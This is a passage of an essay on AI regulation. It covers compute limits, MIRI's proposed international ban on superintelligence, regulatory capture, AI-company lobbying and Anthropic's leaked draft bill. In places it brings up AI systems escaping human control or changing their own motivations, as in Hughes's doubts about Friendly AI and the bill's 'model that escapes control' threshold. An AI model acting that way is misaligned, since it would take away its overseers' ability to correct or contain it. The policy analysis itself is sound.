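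Hibbard's limit looked generous in 2003. He thought machine intelligence would first appear in a facility like one that then ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, a twenty-fifth of the limit. Today his rule would cover a learning system on one chip. A limit on speed gets stricter in practice as chips improve, but a limit on total operations gets looser because developers learn to produce the same ability with fewer operations. An inspector can check a machine's speed before any training begins, but checking a total means finding out what the machine has been doing for weeks.

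### Harm and ruin

Wood's distinction between local harm and global ruin gives regulators a reason to step in before anything goes wrong, since nobody could learn from a ruinous failure afterwards. He compared More's choice between stopping and hurrying to the one facing a traveller who sees a lush valley beyond a dangerous river. The traveller has a third option, which is to take the time to find a safe place for a bridge. Wood called this responsible development.

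In the imaginary case of the company with the risky model, the attack on the hospital is harm, which is terrible for the patients but something other hospitals can learn from. A virus made with the same model's help could mean ruin. On the day of release, nobody knows which of these will happen, if either. A regulator can use Wood's distinction to decide which failures to prevent in advance, but somebody still has to judge which systems could cause them.

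More would leave much of that judgement to courts and insurers. An insurer can demand precautions before it covers a company, but it has little reason to guard against a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

Wood has since moved closer to Hibbard. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), he warned that a few people who controlled systems near human level could become too powerful for everyone else to restrain. Even if they were not bad people, he argued, they would put their own security ahead of other people's needs because they would fear attack by one another, especially if a further advance could give one of them a brief advantage. Wood wants the public to act while it still has some leverage.

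A few months earlier, Wood had written that his main priority had changed from governing human-level AI as it arrived to securing a global pause on any new type of AI that could lead to a self-improving one. He put the chance of this at about two in three, while one of his online critics put it at 1%. Wood's main reason for hope was that American and Soviet leaders changed their attitude to the nuclear arms race in the 1980s, after scientists had described nuclear winter. But those governments owned the weapons they agreed to limit, whereas a pause on AI would also have to stop private companies that expect to make a great deal of money.

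### The technoprogressive case

Hughes supported government control partly because he wanted the technology to go ahead. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that technologies that change human limits can greatly improve people's lives if societies control them democratically. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006), Hibbard complained that a conference on superintelligence had no speaker in favour of regulating it, and suggested Hughes as one. Hughes replied that regulation had received too little attention. He thought people who wanted the work to continue should expect calls for a complete ban and propose moderate rules first.

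In his talk at the following year's summit, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), Hughes suggested that just as people need a licence to drive a car, they should need one for an equally dangerous AI system. He added that if only governments should own nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level. He did not trust a Friendly AI to stay friendly, because motivations can drift and a mind may be able to edit its own. He also wanted the same accountability for people who gained superhuman intelligence, since they could be as dangerous as machines.

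Hughes worried about AI that no developer had decided to release. The Storm Worm, a malicious program in the news at the time, had taken over as many as two million computers and attacked the researchers who tried to examine it. Hughes feared that something similar could evolve in the world's networks and become much more capable. Making developers responsible would do little about a program that had no developer. He wanted an international police structure to watch for such programs, and noted that 40 countries had already agreed in 1996 to restrict trade in some software and supercomputers. He also recognized that the police would probably need powerful AI of their own, which they might not be able to control.

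*Trans-Human Expressway*, a review of Hughes's *Citizen Cyborg* in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes his wish to expand United Nations agencies into a global system for regulating technology. The review points out that the United Nations had just asked countries to ban forms of human cloning, and that transhumanists might dislike its next democratic decision too. Anyone who wants democratic control has to accept that risk, but it weakens Hughes's tactical argument, because moderate rules may not satisfy voters. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI. The group that released the survey was campaigning for a ban, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

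### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Hibbard had also sent the 2006 summit *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), in which he asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would it get others to use its design without government action? This was a serious problem for Yudkowsky's early position, because persuasion and selective support might win over most projects, but one that refused to listen could still destroy everyone.

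Seventeen years later, Yudkowsky also wanted governments to step in. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that this did not go nearly far enough and governments should shut down large training runs everywhere. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes his prediction that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The letter had little effect, and developers went on to train much larger models.

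He had lost his faith in the researchers by then, and AI had come from the brute-force approach he had warned Hibbard about. That approach also made a ban more practical. In 2001 he had expected a ban to drive the work into secrecy, but a project that needs many thousands of specialised chips and a huge amount of electricity is harder to hide than a few programmers.

Yudkowsky could move from opposing regulation to demanding the most severe kind without changing his low opinion of officials' understanding of AI. A licensing office has to decide whether a particular design is safe, and he thinks nobody can do that. Officials who enforce a ban only have to find the chips and measure how much training people do on them. He could therefore support a ban without ever supporting the licensing that many others wanted.

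In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case for a ban at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want treaties to prevent governments from building superintelligence too, as they explain on the book's website in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* Yudkowsky now believes that a ban is the only policy that would work, so he still disagrees with Hibbard, who believed a ban was impossible and wanted a democratic government to make sure that somebody built a safe superintelligence.

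### MIRI's proposed agreement

Yudkowsky once challenged Hibbard to name an enforceable rule, and MIRI's researchers have tried to write one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

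Much of the machinery resembles Hibbard's, although the aim is different.

| | Hibbard's plan of 2003 | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may build superintelligence | A government project, or licensed projects as well | Nobody, possibly for decades |
| Limit on hardware | 10¹⁵ operations a second for a learning machine, unless exempt or approved | Groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, only in monitored facilities |
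| Limit on a training run | None | Approval and monitoring above 10²² operations, and a ban above 10²⁴ |
| Finding violations | Mechanisms in chips, certified data centres, informers | Tracking of chips, power records, intelligence agencies, inspections, whistleblowers |
| Research on better methods | No separate limit | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
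| Countries that refuse | Treaties and international inspections | Export controls and sanctions, then stronger measures |

The hardware limit fits the training limits fairly well. Sixteen H100s at 40% of full speed perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days, so a small group of chips outside the monitored facilities could complete a training run that needed approval. But they would take almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

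The upper limit is so strict that openly available models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, had already passed it. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

Each country would suspect the other of cheating, so the coalition would not rely on declarations. Its members would track new chips from the factory and search for those already in use. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to monitored facilities until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that could show what a chip was doing. They would also check that approved medium-sized training runs used only known methods, because a new method would suggest forbidden research.

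The ban on research is meant to keep the 16-chip limit effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Without the ban, the coalition would have to cut the limit to about five chips after one year and two after two years to keep the same protection. By the third year, even a single chip would be too many. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and do not think it would be right.

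They therefore want to stop the research that makes training more efficient. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, which would make it possible to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. They give no evidence for the figure. A much less effective ban might still work, since it mainly has to slow progress, but a single important discovery could undo years of delay.

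Scher and colleagues warned that their plan would get harder with time. They wanted the halt to begin before AI could do a substantial part of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones, which is more intrusive. Developers now use their models to help build the next ones, so a government that adopted the agreement today would probably need to add such controls. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

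Some other researchers who fear superintelligence are asking only for a delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research foundation known for a grim forecast of AI development, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and does not expect anyone to prevent it permanently.

### What to do about North Korea

In the January 2026 debate, Vita-More asked Yudkowsky how he would deal with people who built AI despite an agreement. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a machine-written summary of the event, he described a scenario in which the United States and China agree that nobody will build it, North Korea goes ahead anyway, and the two powers bomb its data centres with conventional weapons because they fear AI more than nuclear weapons. Mindplex's reviewer, who watched the recording, does not mention North Korea but reports that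 Yudkowsky would count the policy as a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war.

North Korea is a difficult example because it has nuclear weapons, and its enemies could not ensure that a war stayed conventional. The threat would be credible only if the American and Chinese governments believed that a data centre was more dangerous than a nuclear strike. If they could convince other governments of this, few countries would want to build the AI, and there would be little need for bombing.

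The scenario also doesn't cover what happens if China or the United States breaks the agreement. Neither country could easily bomb the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might consider abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

According to Stellar Moments, Sandberg thought a treaty was less fanciful than it sounded, because treaties and the dull documents that go with them have enormous influence on how countries behave. He was more worried that AI is getting smaller and more efficient, which makes it harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, since those need large enrichment plants. He placed AI somewhere between nuclear weapons, which require control from above, and computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check. Much depends on how long defenders have to respond, because they can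 repair a computer system after an attack but may get no second chance against a superintelligence.

Some people object to Yudkowsky even talking about bombing. After an attack on the property of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the AI engineer John Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's article in TIME was violent rhetoric that had helped cause the attack. Liron Shapira, who debated him, completely disagreed in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*. Yudkowsky had written about states enforcing a treaty, which is very different from encouraging private attacks, although that does not make the policy any safer.

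### Would a ban require authoritarian government?

More's main objection in the debate was that governments would need so much power to prevent AI development everywhere that this power would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly argues that a global pause is unlikely ever to work, and that even a successful one would do more harm than good because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny more likely. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, told Yudkowsky that a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence ends up dominant, the outcome he regards as the greatest danger. This could happen, for instance, if one secret project kept going while its competitors obeyed the law.

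Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would hardly change how much power they have. They think the ban need not intrude on the average person's life any more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do. That is plausible for now, because the average person does not own 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. But AI chips have many more legitimate uses than enriched uranium does. Inspectors who checked what the chips were doing could learn a lot about the businesses, hospitals and laboratories that used them.

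Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeys its makers, between one and ten people could control the most powerful technology in existence.

This argument assumes that people can control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve in time. It is still a reasonable reply to More. He doubts that AI will kill everyone, so he needs to explain why the people who own it would not rule everyone else. He could answer that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. That might well work if several developers' AIs stay about equally capable, but not if one developer gets far ahead.

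The objection is strongest against the research ban. To avoid monitoring ordinary people's computers, the ban would have intelligence agencies monitor thousands of researchers and would make it a crime to publish certain ideas. This is far from global tyranny, but it restricts people much more than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest when they call the ban "a drop in the bucket" for governments and society. Scher and colleagues propose international controls, narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards. But the United States and China would run the agreement together at first, and China has no competitive elections in which voters could object. In 2003, Hibbard had hoped that non-democratic governments would gradually disappear.

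His own strict plan is more vulnerable to More's objection than the ban is, because a successful state project would give officials a superintelligence, while a ban would give them inspectors and a list of chips. If the public movement that Hibbard relied on lost the next election, its opponents would inherit the superintelligence.

A national licensing office would need much less power than either. More objects that such offices end up serving themselves or the industry, and he cited American nuclear regulation to Wood as the classic example of the harm they do. Wood wants someone to study where regulation has worked or gone wrong in other industries.

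## Would the companies capture their regulator?

More feared that a regulator would come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, which is usually called regulatory capture. In his reply to Wood, he recommended the work of the American economist Gordon Tullock, which he called vital and too little known. Tullock belonged to a school of economists who stopped assuming that officials act for the public good and studied them as people with their own interests.

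### Large gains for a few, small losses for many

Much of the theory of regulatory capture rests on an observation in Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group organises more easily than a large one because each member gets a big share of whatever the group wins. In a large group, each member gains little and gets it whether or not they helped, so most people leave the work to others.

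George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can give an industry benefits such as subsidies, fixed prices and control over who may enter the business, and the industry can repay politicians with votes and money. Stigler concluded that industries usually get the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. He pointed out that the board that licensed American airlines had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

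Tullock studied the waste that results when companies spend money to win favours from the government and to stop rivals winning them. Society loses whatever the lawyers and lobbyists could have produced instead. He also explained why such favours are hard to withdraw. Someone who has paid a high price for a taxi licence makes only an ordinary profit from it, and would lose heavily if the city let anyone drive a taxi. People who bought shares in a licensed AI developer would have the same reason to defend its licence.

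Suppose a safety rule would cost each of three AI developers $100 million a year, and would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million Americans by one in 10,000. On average it would save 100 lives a year. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the rule is worth $1 billion a year and costs $300 million. But each of 340 million Americans gets only about $3 of safety a year, too little to make many of them write to Congress, while each developer can save $100 million a year by defeating the rule.

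In this example the companies want a weaker rule, while the airlines Stigler described wanted a strict one that kept rivals out. The same imbalance can produce either kind of rule, so a rule's strictness doesn't show whether companies have captured the regulator.

Other organised groups also have a lot at stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies whose work AI threatens. The regulator could therefore protect lawyers from competition with cheap AI legal advice while paying little attention to dangerous viruses. The paper adds that in recent decades technology companies have seldom asked for rules to keep out competitors.

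### A cost that only large companies can afford

Established companies may still gain from a rule that costs them money if it costs their competitors more. R Street, a free-market research institute in Washington, calls this "raising their rivals' costs". A licence could, for example, require every developer, whatever its size, to spend $30 million a year on testing, security and legal work.

| | Large developer | New developer |
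|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Profit before the rule, at 20% of revenue | $4 billion | $20 million |
| Cost of compliance | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.15% | 30% |
| Profit after the rule | $3.97 billion | A loss of $10 million |

If two such newcomers close and their customers move to the large developer, the developer gains $200 million in revenue and $40 million in profit, which is more than the rule cost it. Its directors could sincerely support the rule as a safety measure, and the company would still profit from it.

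A legislature can avoid most of this by exempting small companies or by applying the rule only above a compute threshold. Anyone who trains one of the most advanced models must already pay for an enormous number of chips. A compliance cost of $30 million adds only 3% to a $1 billion training run, so it would not keep out a newcomer who could pay for the training.

Rules that some developers can't obey however much they spend are more worrying. For example, a licence might require developers to be able to withdraw their models, which is impossible once a model has been published for anyone to download. Companies that keep their models on their own computers could still comply. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of cautionary stories posted on an internet forum, describes a licensing law that makes all useful open models illegal in this way. Everyone then has to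 buy intelligence from a few companies, which soon produce more than half of everything manufactured in the United States. The story is deliberately exaggerated, but a law could unintentionally give developers of closed models a large advantage. Whether open models are too dangerous to allow is a separate question, and the companies that sell closed ones are poor judges of it.

### How companies influence officials

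Officials need to know what the newest models can do, and the people who know the most about that are employed by the developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulator, and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI. A company can take advantage of these conditions without lying, by choosing which results to share, offering its own safety policy as the industry standard, or answering a simple question with more documents than the agency's staff can read.

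A regulator with its own experts would depend less on the companies, but the companies pay them much more. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel finds drawbacks in the usual substitutes for hiring experts. Officials can learn a lot by supervising a company's trial of a new product, but they may give that company special treatment. Staff on loan from a developer bring current knowledge, but they may expect to go back, which gives them a reason not to offend it. An official who hopes to work for a developer later has the same reason.

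Companies can influence regulators without offering them jobs or favours. The legal scholar James Kwak has argued that regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, meet socially or look up to. AI researchers have great prestige, and officials may not notice how much they are relying on researchers they admire.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, listed 15 ways companies can influence policy and interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about American AI policy. Fifteen of the experts brought up agenda-setting, or steering discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence on academics, and nine its control of information. Seven mentioned each of the companies' status and their influence on the media.

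The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. The usual warning in public debate was instead that large developers would demand strict licences to shut out small ones. Wei and colleagues noticed that some of the companies and investors who gave that warning stood to gain from having no rules. Their study is useful for understanding how influence might work, but it cannot show how often lobbying changed a decision, because it records the impressions of a small group that apparently included nobody speaking for the companies.

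### What the companies spend

The industry was already hiring lobbyists quickly when those interviews took place. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry organisations hiring 85% of them. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review of official filings by the watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

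The AI developers are catching up with older technology companies in lobbying spending. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as they had in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) found that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company.

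These are small sums for companies that spend many billions on data centres. Tullock noticed that companies in general spend little on lobbying compared with what the favours they get seem to be worth, and economists still argue about why. Lobbying may be a bargain because officials need the information that comes with it, or it may achieve less than its critics think. The filings are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they leave out most of what companies spend on elections, advertising and research grants.

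Election spending is much larger. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes campaign groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that set out to block state AI rules in the 2026 elections and to punish lawmakers who promoted them. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million, about thirteen times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in their latest quarter. Even legislators who take none of this money may respond to it after seeing a colleague lose an election.

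Anthropic has funded groups that oppose Leading the Future, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. But a company that funds campaigns for regulation may still want rules that suit it, and Anthropic soon had to answer the accusation that it did.

### Anthropic's draft law

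On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already introduced a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Both bills would make developers submit to outside evaluation and would override many state laws on advanced AI. But Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's bill was much weaker and might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

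Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics over the following days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and Stanciuc (2026) sets out many of the terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Criticism | Anthropic's reply |
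|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court, which need not defer to the department or to evaluators | The court must consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving it alone | Courts should guard against abuse, but the standard should not be so high that the government never uses the power |
| Danger required | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control | This is too much danger to accept before acting | The figures come from Californian law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
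| Evaluators | They register with the department but need no licence, and developers may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result | They will compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome checks | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
| State powers | Federal law replaces state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | States also lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | The wording was "not precise enough" and the company will revise it |
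| Later changes | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or define a safe model | Only Congress could strengthen the rules, and it is slow | Future proposals may deal with some of the remaining problems |

The imaginary company whose model gives better advice on growing a virus could probably release it under this draft. Its staff cannot rule out that the model would help a novice, but that is much weaker than proof of an imminent attack. The Commerce Department might not have such proof until somebody already had the virus.

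Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment and the dangers of using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic also had a reason to fear officials, apart from any wish to avoid safety rules. Hashim describes the company as protecting itself after a capricious executive branch targeted it. A president who wanted to punish a particular developer could misuse a power to block models immediately.

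In a post on 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), adds that he accepted responsibility for the mistakes, including overly broad wording on state laws.

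Amodei also wrote that in 2024 he had personally written several alternative structures for SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and most of a letter proposing amendments. He had also telephoned the governor, who vetoed the bill anyway. Since then, he wrote, Anthropic had promoted strong bills in several other states and played a key part in passing one in Illinois. Many readers were angry that the head of a private company was drafting laws at all. Some suspected that he wanted strict rules to suppress open models that compete with Anthropic's.

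Critics accused Anthropic of both kinds of capture, writing weak rules to protect itself and strict rules to hold back its rivals. Both accusations could be true of different bills. Amodei's intentions are hard to check, but anyone can read a bill's terms and work out who gains from them.

### Capture or agreement?

Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. By that definition, Anthropic's draft was not capture, since Congress had not passed it. Nor is it capture if a company persuades legislators to adopt a good law, or if officials come up with a bad law on their own, even one that companies profit from.

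This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. Someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone sees a weak law as a disaster, while More might be relieved that the same law wasn't stronger. It is also normal for companies and campaigners to want the same law for different reasons. Economists call such pairs "Baptists and bootleggers", after the American churchgoers who supported bans on selling alcohol and the smugglers who made money from them. R Street warns that sincere campaigners can make industry lobbyists' work easier by persuading legislators to think mainly about harms and controls, but campaigners can still be right about a law that companies profit from.

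A practical test for capture is to ask people who share a company's stated aim, but don't profit from its business, whether they would choose the same terms as the company. The Illinois law may pass this test. Anthropic's federal draft did badly on it, because many of the draft's strongest critics agree with Anthropic that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Could captured rules be worse than none?

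Relying on courts and insurers rather than a central department, as More prefers, would make enforcement of the law harder to capture. A judge hears cases about every kind of business and rarely expects a job from any of them, while the staff of an AI agency would deal with the same few developers for years. But More's arrangement would do little to protect the law itself. Legislatures write much of the law that courts apply, and companies can lobby for limits on their liability. American nuclear companies have had such a limit since 1957.

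*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) goes further and argues that government involvement could increase the danger of catastrophe. Tabarrok expects governments to favour short-term benefits, well-organised groups and their own military power, and therefore to restrain civilian AI while racing to build AI for war. He compares AI safety campaigners to American environmentalists of the 1970s, who won a powerful law requiring officials to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. In his account, the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so it slows the replacement of fossil fuels.

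*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* gives fictional examples of how this might happen without corrupt officials. In one, a safety researcher at an AI developer suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager makes her work on a minor face-recognition fault because the regulator won't approve the model until she fixes it. In another, a group that wants to study how models work cannot get permission to use enough chips, while defence contractors get it easily because the regulator wrote its forms with them in mind.

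Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI and later founded the AI Futures Project, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation already knew governments often fail. He thought the world would be in even more danger without regulation, and compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that he had seen very little written about how capture might make a catastrophe more likely. He worried that governments might become tyrannical or be worse than companies at making AI safe.

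Their disagreement depends largely on how high the risk of catastrophe would be without regulation. Suppose that good regulation would halve that risk, that captured regulation would add five percentage points to it, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. If the risk starts at 80%, it becomes either 40% or 85%, an average of 62.5%, so regulation is well worth trying. If it starts at 10%, it becomes either 5% or 15%, so on average regulation doesn't change it. Two people who agree about how officials behave could therefore still disagree about whether to regulate, because they start from different estimates of the risk.

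Another commenter asked Tabarrok why anyone who distrusts governments for ignoring the long term would trust companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies often plan for the long term better than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects its expected future value. A farmer who is about to retire has a reason to look after the soil, since ruining it would lower the price of the farm. This incentive works because a buyer can inspect the soil and the farmer bears the loss. But a developer's shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, even if its model kills many people.

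### Influence without a regulator

Companies can influence AI policy even when no regulator oversees AI. The campaign groups in the 2026 elections were trying to influence legislatures, and most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about companies preventing or weakening regulation. Under developer discretion, a company has no need to capture a regulator, because it already writes the safety policy and decides whether it has complied.

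A captured regulator is worse than no regulator only if it does additional harm. It might shut out safer competitors, for instance, or reassure the public about a model that nobody has checked properly. It might also give a developer a defence in court, or take the place of a better law.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, makes a similar distinction. It calls capture strong if the public would be better off without the regulation and weak if the regulation still does some good on balance. Suppose the companies in the earlier example cannot defeat the $300 million rule but water it down, so that it saves 40 lives a year instead of 100 and costs them $150 million. At $10 million a life, the lives saved are worth $400 million, which is still more than the rule costs, so the capture is weak. But if the same law also cancels state rules that were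 saving 60 lives at little cost, the public loses more than it gains. This is why the clauses on state law mattered so much in the argument over Anthropic's draft.

Carpenter and Moss also reject the idea that capture is inevitable, and their contributors describe ways to limit it. Wei and colleagues recommend several for AI: technical experts inside government, research money that doesn't come from the industry, independent review of new rules, and officials whose job is to argue for the public. All of these cost money, and companies will always be able to pay more. Publishing drafts is much cheaper. After the leak let outsiders read a text that Anthropic had shown to only a few congressional offices, the company promised within days to revise the wording.

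The risk of capture also depends on the type of rule. Kokotajlo thought testing requirements were especially easy to capture because they might end up restraining everyone except the largest developers. He said his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. He preferred requiring developers to tell the public what their most advanced systems could do and why they believed those systems were safe, so that people outside the agency could judge the answers. He also saw an advantage in a complete pause, which is simpler and so gives companies fewer details to bargain over.

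Protecting an agency from companies can leave it exposed to politicians, a danger Anthropic said its court procedure was meant to prevent. Mowshowitz agrees that a government could abuse the power to block models, or the threat of it, but thinks a court should hear the case after the model is withdrawn. A developer with a good case would lose some revenue while it waited, but if the model was dangerous, nobody could use it in the meantime.

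## Would restrictions push AI work out of sight?

A regulator can control only the work it knows about, even if it resists pressure from every company and politician. Transhumanists have long argued that strict rules on a dangerous technology displace the work to other countries, military programmes or secret projects, including ones inside companies, run by people who care less about safety. They developed this argument in 2000 in reply to Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to give up its most dangerous technologies.

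### The argument with Bill Joy

Joy (2000) feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things on the scale of atoms) and robots more intelligent than people. Governments had developed the worst weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but Joy pointed out that companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and that knowledge alone might one day be enough to cause mass destruction. He saw no realistic alternative to relinquishment, which for him included limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

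He admitted that checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors would have to search computer networks as well as laboratories, scientists would have to report their colleagues despite serious personal consequences, and companies would resist the loss of privacy. He also observed that it is harder to verify that forbidden work has stopped when it resembles legitimate work. This is a serious problem for AI, because a data centre training a model to design medicines looks the same from outside as one training a superintelligence.

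Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers and did not dispute them. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that giving up broad areas of technology would "only push these technologies underground", where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain them. He thought less responsible people, such as terrorists, would then have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He also thought there was no single nanotechnology project to stop, because many projects were making things smaller for many different reasons.

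Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, giving up only the most dangerous part of a field. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that studies nanotechnology, against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another rule would require self-copying machines to get their instructions from a secure central computer rather than carry them. He also wanted oversight by regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He agreed with Joy that some things should be off limits but disagreed about how many.

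A narrow ban gives fewer people a reason to hide their work, but Joy's observation about verification still applies fully. For example, a rule might forbid AI systems that improve themselves without human approval, while allowing all other research. Inspectors would then have to understand what each project was doing, instead of just finding the large training runs.

In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), Max More rejected giving up powerful technologies on any significant scale. He thought a worldwide ban had practically no chance of succeeding, and he warned that a partial one would disarm responsible people while leaving the technologies to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He liked Kurzweil's narrower rules but expected the least cautious developers to refuse those too. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies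 faster to defend themselves.

### An invention that only has to happen once

In 2001, Yudkowsky contrasted a ban on AI with a ban on cloning, which can succeed even if somebody clones a person, as long as cloning remains rare. A ban on AI, he argued, would have to stop everyone from inventing it even once, because the first superintelligence could change everything. At most, he expected the United States and most other countries to adopt a ban while computers went on improving. AI would then come within reach of countries that had refused to comply, later of smaller groups, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement".

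He also expected a ban to drive every project out of public view and stop researchers from sharing ideas about how to make AI Friendly. He thought the people who wanted a ban probably wouldn't notice if it made things worse, because they wouldn't have planned for AI to arrive despite their efforts. But he said a ban would make sense if delaying the technology by a few years were worth letting a country or group that ignored the ban develop it first.

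Prisco made the most recent version of the argument after the Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. In Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), he predicted that a Western ban would give China a monopoly and that North Korea, Iran, criminals and terrorists might build superintelligences in secret. He thinks the only protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one. He also believes creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty, so he would oppose a ban even if it worked perfectly.

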